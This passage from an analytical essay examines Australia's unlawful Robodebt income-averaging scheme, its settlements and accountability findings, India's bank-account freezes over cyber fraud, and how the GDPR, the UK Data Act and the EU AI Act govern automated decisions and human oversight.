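The system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850. A 10% penalty raises this to A$6,435. She owes nothing, and her employer's total and her own reports were both correct.

*Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the case of Ms H, who had left a job in November 2010. The tax data showed her working there all year, and the system produced a debt of A$5,874.53. She uploaded bank statements and an employment contract, but a compliance officer repeated the system's mistake, and a debt collector demanded the full amount. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

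Such errors were predictable from the department's own data. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the data for a later inquiry, reports in Austaxpolicy that at most about one in ten recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year, and fewer than 3% of young people on benefits did. Averaging sometimes favoured the recipient, according to Glenn, but the department had never modelled how often it overstated or understated a debt.

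The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion (press reports often say A$1.73 billion) from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of the 433,000 did owe money once staff had recalculated their debts from payslips, though the original claims against them were still unlawful.

### From investigating people to making them disprove a debt

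The department had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply exact pay dates. Under Robodebt, the department stopped using its power to question employers, and the person had to find the evidence.

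*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces long extracts from the inquiry's report, shows how hard this was. The debts went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online, where the department made most of its savings.

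If someone did not reply, the system treated the averaged figure as correct. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected averaging to decide most cases. Many letters went to old addresses. Other people confirmed online that their annual income was correct, but were not warned that the system would average it. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

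The share of discrepancies that were real overpayments probably fell too. The department planned 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, about 39 times the old number. Officers had already picked out the riskiest discrepancies each year, so the remaining ones were less likely to be real overpayments. The new system therefore needed more careful checking than the old one, but the department had removed the officers' best source of information. The department then went from a limited release of about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week without properly evaluating its pilot.

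### Five years of warnings

The first legal warning came in late 2014, when lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later claimed that no legislation was needed and that the method of assessing income would not change.

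By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with false debts, and the main association of welfare charities had written to the minister explaining the averaging problem. The Ombudsman's investigation that year should have been another chance to stop the scheme. Glenn recommended many improvements but accepted that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. Ms H's debt met that standard, but it proved wrong when somebody checked her bank statements.

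Glenn also disputed critics' claim that the system had a 20% error rate. About 20% of the people who received a letter had no debt once they explained the discrepancy, about the same share as under the old manual process. Glenn was right that a letter asking for an explanation is not a mistaken debt. But the 20% figure cannot include false debts among people who never replied, whose income the system was certain to average.

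The *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, from Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015. An oversight body that relies on the operator for information can therefore end up protecting the system it is checking.

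By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases, according to Murphy. The government neither changed the system nor appealed to a court, whose ruling could have settled the question for everyone. Each tribunal decision corrected only one person's debt, and the software went on producing thousands more. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same problem could not easily cite them.

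The scheme ended because of a court case over Deanna Amato's debt of A$2,754. Amato had worked for half of a tax year and studied for the other half. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, says the government sent letters to her old address, added a penalty and seized her tax refund before she knew about the supposed debt. On 27 November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt was invalid.

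### What the settlements paid

In 2020 the government promised to cancel the debts and refund the A$751 million. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, including legal costs, without any admission of liability. After the main legal costs, the roughly 394,000 people who qualified received an average of about A$260 each, essentially as interest on money the government should not have taken. About 202,000 class members received nothing, because the government had based their debts on income details they supplied themselves.

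Murphy approved that settlement partly because there was little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents led to new claims of misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers and cause harm. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the same court considered the case for misfeasance especially strong from 2017 onward, but no trial tested it because the government settled.

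The new agreement provides A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the first settlement, and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving a loss. Most others who qualify can take A$1,000 if they show they suffered a loss. Anyone eligible can instead claim individually, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. For the first time, close relatives can also claim if a debt contributed to a person's death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

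About 125,000 people registered for the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After the litigation funder takes A$35 million, they will receive at most about A$3,500 each on average. The first settlement had not required registration, and some members objected that vulnerable people would miss the deadline. Any money left over goes back to the government. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments are due to begin in mid-2028.

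The New Daily also reports that Robodebt cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the cancelled debts plus the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money that nobody lawfully owed. The payments to victims and lawyers were about A$660 million, not counting the cost of running the scheme and its refunds. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

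### Who was held responsible for Robodebt

The Royal Commission concluded in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison knew the plan relied on averaging and had been told it needed legislation, but did not ask why the final proposal said otherwise. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

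The inquiry also referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as five officials and Morrison. On 11 March 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended, the commission published its finding that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not (NACC, 2026). It did not refer either of them for prosecution, because their most important admissions are not admissible in a criminal court.

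The averaging worked as officials intended, and the people who could have stopped it were ministers, lawyers and managers, so the main fault did not lie with a programmer or the software. This fits the argument that automation moves discretion from front-line staff to those who design the rules. An interim phase in 2015 also counts against blaming the automation alone, because staff then raised debts manually by the same method, on about 100,000 discrepancies.

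Law reform has lagged behind the findings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Under that framework, people would have a clear route to review, and experts could inspect the rules and algorithms. In 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. By November it had not announced a date for a draft, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill in September, listed in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It was still before the House in November.

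Meanwhile, automation has spread. Since November 2025, a compulsory tool has set older people's level of home care from human assessors' answers, and the assessors cannot override it. The health department received 834 requests for internal review. Before the vote on a disability insurance bill, iTnews reported that it would let computers make decisions that call for judgment or discretion. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported in August that parliament had passed the bill. People affected may not know that a computer was involved. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a review of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only four of which disclosed doing so.

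### India's cyber-fraud system

India built a pipeline for fraud, where delay is much more costly. A victim can call 1930 or use a national website, and the system alerts the bank that received the money. The bank can hold the money if it is still there. If it has moved, the alert goes to the next bank. This can take hours, while a written police request might take weeks.

The Home Ministry told parliament in December 2025 that the system had saved more than 71 billion rupees, about $800 million, across 2.3 million complaints since 2021. That is about 31,000 rupees per complaint. The total is for money that banks stopped before fraudsters could take it, not money returned to victims. All of it counts as saved only if fraudsters would otherwise have taken it. Reported losses in 2024 alone were about 228 billion rupees, so even on the official figures, the system did not save most of the stolen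 money.

As in Thailand, stolen money often reaches an honest seller's account. The bank can place a hold, sometimes called a lien, on the disputed sum and leave the owner free to use the rest. It can instead impose a "debit freeze", which blocks every outgoing payment, including wages, rent and loan instalments. A freeze secures no more of the stolen money than a hold does, so it needs further justification, such as evidence that the owner is a money mule.

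Indian courts have increasingly demanded such a reason. The criminal procedure code that took effect in 2024 lets police seize property as possible evidence, but requires them to go through a magistrate to attach the proceeds of crime. In November 2025 the Bombay High Court held that police could not use their seizure power to freeze bank accounts and had to go to a magistrate. In January 2026 the Delhi High Court ruled for Malabar Gold, a jewellery chain whose account was frozen during an investigation of someone else's fraud. The court found that freezing the account of a business not shown to be complicit was disproportionate and violated its constitutional rights. Other courts continued to receive such cases, and the Karnataka High Court ruled on the issue in June 2026.

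A bank could hold the disputed sum immediately while a magistrate decides whether to do more. Police could reasonably object to waiting for the magistrate, since a thief can empty an account long before the file is read, but that risk justifies an immediate hold on the disputed sum, not freezing the whole account for months. In terms of the break-even condition, this keeps most of the benefit of speed and greatly reduces C.

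A procedure that the Home Ministry approved in January 2026 partly achieves this. It lets victims recover sums below 50,000 rupees without a court order and tells banks to lift a hold after 90 days if no court has extended it, though that is still a long time for a small trader to go without working capital. The Supreme Court has also taken up a case on a standard national procedure.

Responsibility is harder to assign in India than in Australia, because a victim, several banks and a police force in another state may each have contributed to one freeze. The usual remedy is to unblock the account. Malabar Gold could afford to ask a High Court for this, but a vegetable seller with 3,000 rupees on hold probably could not, since a lawyer would cost more than the frozen amount.

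### How long a remedy takes

The table counts from the first harm, and some of the dates are approximate.

| Case | Time until the practice stopped or changed | What people received, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 4 years 4 months | Refunds from 2020, a first settlement after about 7 years and a second after 11 to 13 |
| Michigan's MiDAS | 1 year 10 months | Class action settlement after more than 9 years |
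| HMRC's child benefit rollout | About two months | Backdated payments within months, compensation for 51 people by April 2026 |
| Israel's phone tracking | About a year | Release from quarantine for those who objected successfully |
| Canada's account freezes | About a week | Release of accounts within days, with the court case unfinished after more than four years |
| India's account freezes | Still in use, with new limits | Release case by case |

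HMRC changed course quickly because its phone lines and case results showed the problem within weeks, and it accepted the evidence. Australia's government had the same kind of information by early 2017 but defended the scheme for almost three more years. The speed of correction therefore depended more on how the operators responded to complaints than on how automated the systems were. Compensation was slow even where the operator stopped quickly, because people had to prove that the action was unlawful and what they had lost as a result.

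We cannot infer from these cases how long a remedy usually takes, because they include only failures that someone could expose. Under Robodebt, hundreds of thousands of people received similar letters, each naming a sum of money. Even so, the class action needed a law firm willing to work on a no-win, no-fee basis, and Murphy doubted that anyone could have brought it otherwise. A customer whose payments keep failing for no stated reason has no letter to show a lawyer and may never learn that others have the same problem. The table also omits quickly fixed mistakes, such as those a bank corrected the same afternoon, because nobody had reason to investigate them.

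### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is meant to protect people before harm occurs. It gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by law.

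Under the first two exceptions, the operator must let the affected person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Under the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as reasons a country might pass such a law. None of these rules requires a person to approve the action beforehand, so a bank can hold a payment automatically and provide human intervention afterwards.

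An operator could try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the pipeline between two organisations. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores but leaves lending decisions to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA would not fully explain the score, arguing that it had not made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the bank would be unable to give one and the agency would have no duty to.

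This reasoning should also cover shared fraud scores, such as those Project Hertha's payment system sent to banks, if the banks nearly always acted on them. It is less clear how much influence a score needs before the word "strongly" applies. In the German case, a poor score almost always meant a refusal. In the European Commission's experiment, the discriminatory AI changed who was selected even though professionals often did not follow it. A court that looked only at how often people agreed with the AI might miss this influence.

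In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of how an automated system actually used their data. A company cannot refuse just by calling the method a trade secret, because a court or regulator can weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. In fraud detection, a detailed explanation would help a criminal customer avoid the next alert. Anti-money-laundering law may also forbid a bank from telling customers that it has reported them.

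### The UK's looser rule

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they have a lawful basis for using the data. They must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

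A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can define by regulation what that means in particular cases. The definition matters for cases like HMRC's child benefit suspensions, where staff decided each one, so HMRC could argue that the rules did not apply. But during the rollout these staff acted without the payroll check that had cleared many families in the pilot. A sensible test would be whether reviewers had the information and authority to reach a different decision, and how often they did.

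The Act creates a simpler legal basis for using data to detect or prevent crime, but the UK government kept a restriction under which organisations cannot rely on it for solely automated significant decisions. A bank whose fraud system freezes accounts without human involvement therefore needs a different basis, such as a legal obligation or its ordinary legitimate interests, which it must balance against the customer's interests.

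### The EU AI Act's delayed duties

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it safely. Organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The rules do not generally require a person to approve every action, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, can satisfy them.

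The article also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. In Microsoft's phishing experiment, analysts who were warned about the agent's error rate still missed many of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared. Training overseers to be aware of the bias may therefore satisfy the law without helping them catch many errors. Regulators would learn more if they required operators to plant errors and report how many their reviewers found.

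These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Even then, most of the pipelines described so far would fall outside the high-risk rules, as the table shows.

| Pipeline, if it ran in the EU | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act's high-risk duties |
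|---|---|---|
| Contact-tracing notice | Not if it only gives advice, but probably if it orders quarantine | Not a listed use |
| Isolating a computer | Rarely, because few isolations affect a person seriously enough | Generally not, if the software serves only cybersecurity |
| Holding a payment or freezing an account | Yes, if fully automated and serious, unless an exception applies | No, because the Act exempts financial fraud detection |
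| Stopping or recovering benefits | Yes, if fully automated, unless a law authorises it | Yes, if the software counts as AI |
| Trading halt | No, because it applies to a market and not a person | Not a listed use |

Both laws also exempt national security. The exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so it might not cover a security service that traced infections, as Israel's did. Police investigations come under a separate EU directive with its own limits on automated decisions. The exemption for fraud detection has a practical justification, since strict duties could slow down defences that criminals constantly test. But it also means the AI Act's oversight rules do not apply to account freezes, where a false positive can cut someone off from their salary.

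The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt either. Recovering benefits is a listed use, but the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as dividing a year's pay by 26. Article 22 of the GDPR would have been a greater obstacle, because the government would have needed a law that authorised it to produce debts without human involvement and protected the people affected.
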